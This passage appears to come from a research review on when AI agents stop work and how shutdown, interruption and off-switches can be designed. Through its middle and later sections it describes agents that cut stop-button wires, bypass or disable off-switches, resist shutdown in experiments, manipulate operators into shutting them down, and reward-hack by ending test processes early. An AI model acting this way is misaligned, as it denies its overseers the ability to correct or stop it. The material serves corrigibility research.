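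The evidence for the written explanations is weaker. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to tell the matched conversations apart, the model trained on pairs without explanations was right 84.9 per cent of the time, compared with 66.3 per cent for the full method. They argue that the full method still learned better internal representations, because a simple classifier trained on those representations did better. That test used only about 30 conversations, and its confidence intervals overlap.

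CaRT's main training teaches the model to reproduce labels, so it isn't reinforcement learning, but Liu and colleagues added a reinforcement learning stage in some experiments. The model received +1 for stopping when the success rate was at least 0.5 or for continuing when it was lower, and −1 otherwise. This stage tended to make conversations longer and brought no gain in mathematics.

The reward may explain the extra length. If a case is so hard that the success rate never reaches 0.5, the correct choice under this reward is always to continue, even when further questions are useless. This happens because the reward is based on the model's current success rate, although the value of continuing depends on how much further questions could raise that rate.

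### Agents that stop after handing in their work

Agents that work for hours decide when they are done, even though no one has built a stopping rule for them. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, studied records from two benchmarks on which agents can submit work repeatedly and keep their best score. AutoLab has 36 research and engineering tasks with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours. In 66 per cent of its 665 usable runs, the agent chose to stop, typically after about a third of the budget. FrontierSWE has 34 software tasks with a limit of 20 hours, and 77 per cent of its 1,517 runs ended early. The records don't include the reason, but nearly all of those runs ended shortly after a submission.

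The models differed widely. GPT-5.5 chose to stop in 97 per cent of its AutoLab runs and GLM-5.2 in 38 per cent.

To find out what triggers a stop, Zheng and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same task at the same point in the budget. Agents tended to stop soon after submitting work, whether or not it had improved their score. After controlling for this, neither the current score nor the time since the last improvement predicted a stop. On AutoLab, the last submission before a stop set a new best score only 26 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the same runs' other submissions. About 87 per cent of stops came with a message that the work was complete, and agents checked the clock in only one run in ten.

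Runs that ended early often still had room to improve their scores. Zheng and colleagues compared each of them with runs of the same model on the same task that were within 5 points of its score when it stopped and kept going. By the deadline, the runs that continued had gained a further 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE.

This isn't quite an experiment, because the agents that kept going may have had a promising idea that the others lacked. Forcing a stopped agent to continue might therefore produce a smaller gain. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that neither benchmark tested this, but they cite another benchmark, Infrathon, whose designers did. In three selected runs, they made agents continue after the agents had declared their work complete, and scores rose by 7 to 25 per cent.

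### When more time is worth having

Zheng and colleagues also worked out when a run ought to stop. Let B be its best score so far and R a reference score for the task, such as one that other models' runs often reach. The *headroom* is g = R − B. In each step, the run sets a new best with probability π, which falls as the time since its last improvement grows. The expected size of an improvement, μ(g), grows with the headroom. If each step costs c points, the expected gain from one more step is

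πμ(g) − c

The agent incurs the cost c for continuing, unlike a deliberation cost, which it incurs for stopping. As an example with invented numbers, suppose c is 0.5 and the average improvement is 40 per cent of the headroom. The chance of an improvement is 10 per cent just after the last one and 5 per cent after a long period without one.

| Headroom | πμ(g) just after an improvement | πμ(g) after a dry spell | What to do |
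|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.2 | 0.6 | continue |
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.4 | continue at first, unclear after a dry spell |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.2 | stop |

At a headroom of 30, one more step gains points on average even after a dry spell, so stopping would be a mistake. At 10, one more step loses points on average even just after an improvement, when the chance of success is highest. Later steps can't do better, because headroom never grows. A dry spell can change the decision only in between. There, the next step alone loses 0.1 points on average, but a success would make the following steps more promising, so the theorem doesn't determine whether to stop.

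The records fit these assumptions. A run that was 10 points behind other runs of the same model made improvements that were 6.5 points larger on AutoLab and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE. After a period without improvement, the next improvement was less likely but not smaller. Two GLM-5.2 runs had each gone a tenth of the budget without improving. The one with 65 points then gained 22.7, and the one with 91 gained 1.0. A supervising program that stopped every stalled run would have stopped both.

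Zheng and colleagues derived practical rules from the theory and tested them by replaying the recorded runs. Starting a fresh run whenever an agent quit, and keeping the best result, added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. Restarting stalled runs as well gave worse results than restarting only after an agent quit. A program that stopped runs according to their headroom beat the best simpler rules by 5.9 points on AutoLab and 5.4 on FrontierSWE when both used half the time budget on average. The program needs scores from other models on the same task, which a user with a new problem won't have.

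Stopping early can still be sensible if time is scarce. On AutoLab, GPT-5.5 gained the fewest points per hour of its time budget but the second most per hour worked. This is partly because early hours are the most productive, but it still ranked third when Zheng and colleagues compared all the models over the same early period.

### Whether the reward taught them to stop

The AutoLab and FrontierSWE records don't show that a training reward caused the early stops. Zheng and colleagues studied models that were already trained, and the benchmark scores were not the rewards used to train them. A reward for passing a test could cause early stops, since an agent that expects its work to pass gains nothing by improving it. But an agent trained to copy human work might also stop after submitting its own, because people usually do.

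Shorter tasks provide more direct evidence that a reward can teach a model to stop too soon. The Kimi Team found that models trained under a strict length limit often cut their reasoning short even when they later had more tokens to use. *Kimi K2.5* therefore alternates between two kinds of training phase. In one, on problems the model already solves often enough, it gets no reward for a correct answer that exceeds a length budget. In the other, it can use the full length. On an earlier Kimi model, this shortened the output by 25 to 30 per cent with almost no loss of performance. To test whether something similar happens over hours of work, researchers would have to train otherwise identical agents with different rewards and compare when they stop.

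On AutoLab, an agent can't raise its score by stopping, because the benchmark grades the work and keeps the best result. Stopping can raise the score if a grading program judges success by how a process ended. Anthropic reported in a November 2025 paper on reward hacking that coding agents had gained credit by ending a test process early. Such an agent can stop too soon without undervaluing further work, because the early exit itself earns the reward.

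## Being stopped from outside

A person or a supervising program can also stop an agent before it decides it is done. A permanent stop cuts off the reward the agent could still have earned, so its incentives depend on what the designer gives it in place of that reward.

Suppose a robot gets 10 points for finishing a job. On half of all days, an operator presses a stop button before the robot finishes, and the robot gets w points instead. The robot can cut the button's wire or press the button itself, and either action loses it 0.5 points.

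| Value of a stop, w | Leave the button alone | Cut the wire | Press the button | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9.5 | −0.5 | cut the wire |
| 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 | leave it alone |
| 12 | 11 | 9.5 | 11.5 | press it |

The robot leaves the button alone if w is between 9 and 11. If tampering takes only 0.1 points of effort, that range shrinks to between 9.8 and 10.2. At exactly 10, the robot is also indifferent to whether the button works, so if the wire comes loose by accident, the robot won't spend effort fixing it.

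Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) proved general versions of both failures in *Corrigibility*. An agent will accept some loss to prevent a shutdown that it values too little, or to cause one that it values too much. The second failure can be dangerous, because an agent that can't press its own shutdown button might do harm on purpose so that the operators press it. Soares and colleagues argue that penalties for tampering don't remove the problem, because the agent still gains from avoiding the stop and so has a reason to look for methods the penalties don't cover.

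Researchers dispute how much this matters for real systems. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, cite several experiments in which frontier language models resisted shutdown in toy settings. But *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the informal and formal arguments both need substantial further assumptions and evidence to support fears of an existential risk.

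### Compensation for a stop

A fixed compensatory reward of 10 works only while finishing the job is worth 10. If the job becomes worth 40, the robot again has a reason to cut the wire. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI watched by a person with a finger on a detonator, and asked what would happen if the AI were indifferent to the outcome.

Soares and colleagues analyse a version that recalculates the payment as circumstances change. The agent has one utility function for its normal task, U_N, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. If nobody presses the button, it receives U_N. If somebody does, it receives U_S plus a correction that depends on its earlier action a:

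f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

If the job is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 3, the correction is 7 and the total is 10. If the job becomes worth 40, the correction rises to 37. The agent still shuts down after a press, because its actions after the press don't affect the correction, and shutting down scores higher under U_S.

Before any press, this agent behaves exactly as if the button will never be pressed, which causes two problems. In the first, the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machinery obey the stop button takes effort worth 0.01 points. If the agent skips this step and someone presses the button, the runaway machinery lowers U_S by 1,000, but the correction rises by 1,000.01 to compensate. The agent therefore skips the step, no matter how little effort it takes or how much harm results.

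The second problem involves a coin toss that gives the agent 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5 points. But it can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands on tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 points after tails as well. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. They suggest that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix it, but they see the machinery problem as harder because it comes from the compensation itself. Armstrong's version avoids the machinery problem but still makes agents act on false beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles.

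### Leaving interruptions out of the learning

Some stops are temporary. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong consider a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the robot earns 0. This gives the robot more reason to stay indoors, even though the designers still want the boxes brought in.

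Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat the interruption as a temporary policy that the designers impose on the agent. They point out that an interruption is much like an option, since it has a rule for when to begin and a policy to follow. It changes the agent's actions but not its environment, so a suitable learning rule can ignore it.

*Q-learning* and *Sarsa* are two standard rules for updating Q(s, a). They differ in how they value the next state s′:

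- Q-learning moves the estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), using the best available next action.
- Sarsa moves it towards r + γ Q(s′, a′), using the action the agent actually takes next.

Suppose carrying on from s′ is worth 10 and standing still there is worth 2, with γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward. Q-learning uses a target of 9 whether or not the operator forces the robot to stand still. Sarsa's target is 9 without an interruption and 1.8 with one, which averages 5.4 if the operator interrupts half the time. If another route is worth 6 and never leads to an interruption, Sarsa learns to take it, while Q-learning still learns to go through s′.

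Orseau and Armstrong proved that, under standard conditions, Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best without interruptions, and that Sarsa in general does not. Sarsa needs only a small change to converge to that policy too. When the operator forces an action, the modified algorithm updates its estimate with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which it can't do if the operator always overrides it in some of them. The program therefore has to ignore some interruptions early in training and let the chance of obeying rise slowly towards 1, which is a drawback for an emergency stop. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether all methods that adjust a policy directly can be made safe in this way, and how to handle scheduled stops. An agent that knows it will be stopped at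 2 a.m. should put its work in order first, but it has no reason to if it doesn't take interruptions into account.

### The off switch in a gridworld

The guarantee for Q-learning also fails if the interruption changes the environment instead of the agent's action, because the agent then learns about it like any other hazard. The off-switch world of Leike and colleagues works this way. A narrow corridor leads to a goal worth 50 points, and each step loses 1 point. One tile in the corridor has a 50 per cent chance of holding the agent there until the episode ends at 100 steps. A button off the direct path disables the interruption.

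Suppose the direct path takes 6 steps and the detour by the button takes 12. The direct path scores 44 half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −28, while the detour always scores 38. The agent therefore earns more reward on average by disabling the mechanism. The hidden performance score counts only the episodes without an interruption, in which the direct path scores 44 and the detour 38. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is imperfect and can fail if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted.

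In 2017, Leike and colleagues tested two deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, on their gridworlds. Both agents learned to increase the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden scores wherever those scores differed from the reward. The researchers had expected this because neither agent had any mechanism for dealing with such problems.

When Çağatan and Zhao repeated the test with language models in 2026, they limited episodes to 50 steps:

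| Model | Hidden score | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −45.92 | −46.55 |
| GPT-5-mini | −17.77 | −33.36 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 30.41 | −8.92 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 41.27 | −1.64 |

An agent that never reaches the goal loses about 50 points, so GPT-4.1-mini's low hidden score probably means it rarely found the goal, not that it resisted interruption. The best hidden score, 41.27, is about as high as the test allows. But Çağatan and Zhao read the reasoning of the model that earned it and found that it had mistaken the interruption tile, marked "I", for an item to collect. It walked onto the tile and, when it could no longer move, concluded that the item "must have been picked up". An agent that accepts interruption and one that doesn't know what the tile does can therefore get the same hidden score.

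### A stop as information

The robot in the first example treats a press as a loss or a gain, but it could also treat the press as evidence that its plan is bad. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what that utility is. The robot can bypass the off switch and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to stop it.

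Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows the plan's true value and stops only bad plans, waiting for the person's decision is worth 7 on average. The robot therefore gains 3 points by leaving the switch in place. It would also give up as many as 3 points to repair a broken switch, while the indifferent robot would give up none.

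Whether the robot should wait depends on why the person presses the switch. If presses came at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 2, so the robot would bypass the switch. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 10e, and the robot does better to act at once when e is above 0.3. A robot that is certain its plan is worth 10 has a reason to bypass anyone who might stop it by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

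A designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because that makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff, in which the robot must be uncertain enough to defer but certain enough to be useful.

Soares and colleagues had raised a different objection a year earlier. Suppose the designers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it learn what provides this. The agent is uncertain whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. It is uncertain only about which drug to use, so the attempt to stop it doesn't count as evidence against drugging people.

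The game also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot may avoid shutdown even when it shares a rational person's goals, if each can see things the other can't. For example, the person may know only that plans of this kind lose 2 points on average, so they would stop them all. A robot that has seen that this particular plan is worth 5, and can't pass that on, serves the shared goal better by bypassing the switch. But an operator couldn't tell this robot from one that was wrong.

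### Shutdown as the goal

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes making shutdown the agent's only final goal, an extreme version of the robot that gets 12 points for a stop. The agent does useful work because its designers block access to shutdown until it completes its tasks. Designers worried about hacking, for instance, can lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code. An agent that learns to break codes will open the safe and switch itself off, so the goal acts as a tripwire.

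Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown, as a goal, is easier to define and reward than human flourishing, and that it gives the agent less reason to keep gathering resources. An agent told to make a thousand paperclips can always make more in case it has miscounted, whereas an agent that has shut down can't do anything more. They cite the theorem on negative rewards and death in universal agents as a possible way to give an agent this goal.

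The main objection, raised by Soares and colleagues, is that such an agent will threaten or manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this failure is safe, because the designers can switch the agent off and try again with better barriers. The designers could also shut the agent down slowly, first cutting its computing power until it can no longer misbehave, so that threats would bring shutdown no sooner than honest work. This reply is convincing for an agent that produces disturbing pictures to get attention, but less so for one whose first threat could do serious damage. Goldstein and Robinson leave open whether good barriers are possible for a superintelligent agent.

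Training could also instil a goal slightly different from shutdown. An agent rewarded for pressing a shutdown button may come to value the press itself, and then it has a reason to disconnect the button so that it can keep pressing. The agent might also build helpers that don't seek shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to avoid this, because it would face the same risk of losing control of its creations as human designers do.

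### No preference between lengths of operation

A small change in value can break exact indifference. If an agent values being stopped and finishing its job at 10 each, adding 0.1 to the job's value gives it a reason to cut the wire, provided tampering carries no penalty. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes an agent whose lack of preference survives such changes. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories (possible "lives") of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

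Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. These choices are possible, though no single utility scale can represent them. With some further conditions, Thornley's rule implies that the agent maximises expected utility as if it couldn't affect when it will be shut down. It then won't give anything up to delay or hasten a shutdown, even if its other goals are bad.

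One objection is that an agent with gaps in its preferences could accept a series of trades that leave it paying for something it could have had for free, so it might fill the gaps to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this loss without filling the gaps, by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but an engineer only needs the agent to be able to do it.

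To train such agents, Cullen and colleagues run the same small grid many times and reduce the reward for repeating a length. In one grid, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press a button that delays shutdown and reach a coin worth 4. The reward for a coin worth c in run i is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here a is the number of earlier runs of the chosen length, k is the number of available lengths, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, and λ is 0.9. Dividing by m makes the small coin on a short run worth as much as the large coin on a long one. If the first two runs were short, the reward for the third is multiplied by 0.9 if it is short and by 1.11 if it is long. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing a length at random and collecting the best coin available at that length.

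Cullen and colleagues measured agents' *usefulness*, the share of the available coin value collected at the chosen length, and *neutrality*, the entropy of the choice of length. In grids they had not trained on, two kinds of reinforcement learning agent scored 0.74 and 0.75 on usefulness and 0.75 and 0.77 on neutrality. They were 11 and 18 per cent more useful than agents trained on the ordinary coin reward, possibly because choosing the length at random reduced overfitting. A fine-tuned language model scored 1.0 on usefulness and 0.96 on neutrality.

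These results show that the reward can produce the intended pattern of choices in new but similar tasks. However, the language model only picked from five written plans, and none of the agents faced a person trying to stop it. An agent that won't give anything up to change when it is shut down also has no reason to repair a loose wire in its shutdown mechanism. Thornley chose to focus on shutdown alone, whereas Soares and colleagues also want an agent to repair its safety measures.

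### Training an agent to avoid being stopped

Some researchers want the agent to avoid stops. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, consider a passenger who ends a ride in a self-driving car after too much discomfort. Each bad action adds a hidden cost, and the probability of termination after total cost C is

1 / (1 + e^(b − C))

If b is 4 and each mistake has a cost of 1, the chance of termination at the next step is about 12 per cent after two mistakes and 50 per cent after four. The agent receives no reward after termination. It estimates the costs by observing when termination happens and when it doesn't, and it discounts future reward more heavily when termination is likely.

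Tennenholtz and colleagues asked five people to mark where they would have stopped recorded drives from a driving game. They then trained a model on the 512 marked stops to simulate a passenger who can end the drive. The best version of their method scored 11.8, compared with 7.4 for an ordinary agent with a fixed penalty for each termination. They argue that avoiding termination is aligned with maximising reward, because an agent that lasts longer can collect more reward.

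That is reasonable when the agent can avoid a stop only by driving better. In their model, termination depends only on the accumulated costs, and no action disables the brake or hides a mistake from the passenger. If such an action existed, the same objective would reward it, just as the robot gains by cutting the wire when a stop is worth 0. Stops are therefore useful feedback only while the agent can't tamper with the process that produces them.

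### Stopping a hierarchy

All of these works analyse or test agents without a hierarchy of options, so any application to hierarchies is an inference. The nearest parallel is *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which considers several learners that operators can interrupt independently and warns that these interruptions may change the joint policy they learn.

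A stop should end every running option at once. If the operator's signal reached only the top option in the system of Riemer and colleagues, the agent would carry on until every option below it had ended. Stopping an orchestrator doesn't stop dozens of sub-agents running in parallel unless the supervising program keeps track of them and ends them too. An indifferent orchestrator would not put even a small effort into making its sub-agents stoppable, for the same reason as the agent with the heavy machinery, so the designers have to build this ability into the program that runs the sub-agents. They also need a safe policy to take over after a stop, since a robot arm that goes limp may drop what it is holding.

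The training program must then decide how to record the stop. Suppose an option for fetching boxes from outside is worth 10 and one for sorting boxes indoors is worth 9. Halfway through fetching, an operator stops the option. Continuing would have been worth 10, while choosing again from there is worth 6. If this happens on half of all trips, and we ignore discounting, the upper level learns these values:

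| How the program records the stop | Value used at the stop | Learned value of fetching |
|---|---|---|
| As an episode ending | 0 | 5 |
| As the option's own exit | 6 | 8 |
| As if the option had continued | 10 | 10 |

Only the last method keeps the upper level choosing to fetch. Q-learning at the upper level isn't enough, because the stop happens while the option is running, so at that level it looks like part of the environment. The program has to update the option's value at each step, computing the value on arrival with the option's own β instead of the forced exit. This is the same change made to Sarsa, applied to options. Deleting the interrupted trips is not a safe substitute, since Orseau and Armstrong warn that it is also likely to introduce a bias.

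A stop also affects each level's score differently. An upper level with 10 points still to earn loses those points. A lower level that loses 1 point per step until it reaches its subgoal gains from the same stop if the program records it as an ending worth 0. Compensation that makes the upper level indifferent doesn't change the lower level's score, just as exit values don't affect a subtask whose score ends at the door. The designer would have to calculate a separate correction for each level.

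Option-critic and many language-model orchestrators learn by making the decisions that led to reward more likely. The program should at least leave forced actions and exits out of these updates, so that the agent doesn't learn to repeat or avoid a choice it never made. This may not remove all the bias, because the interruption still changes which states the agent sees and which rewards it collects. Leike and colleagues write that such methods are not safely interruptible as they stand, but that a simple modification can sometimes make them so.
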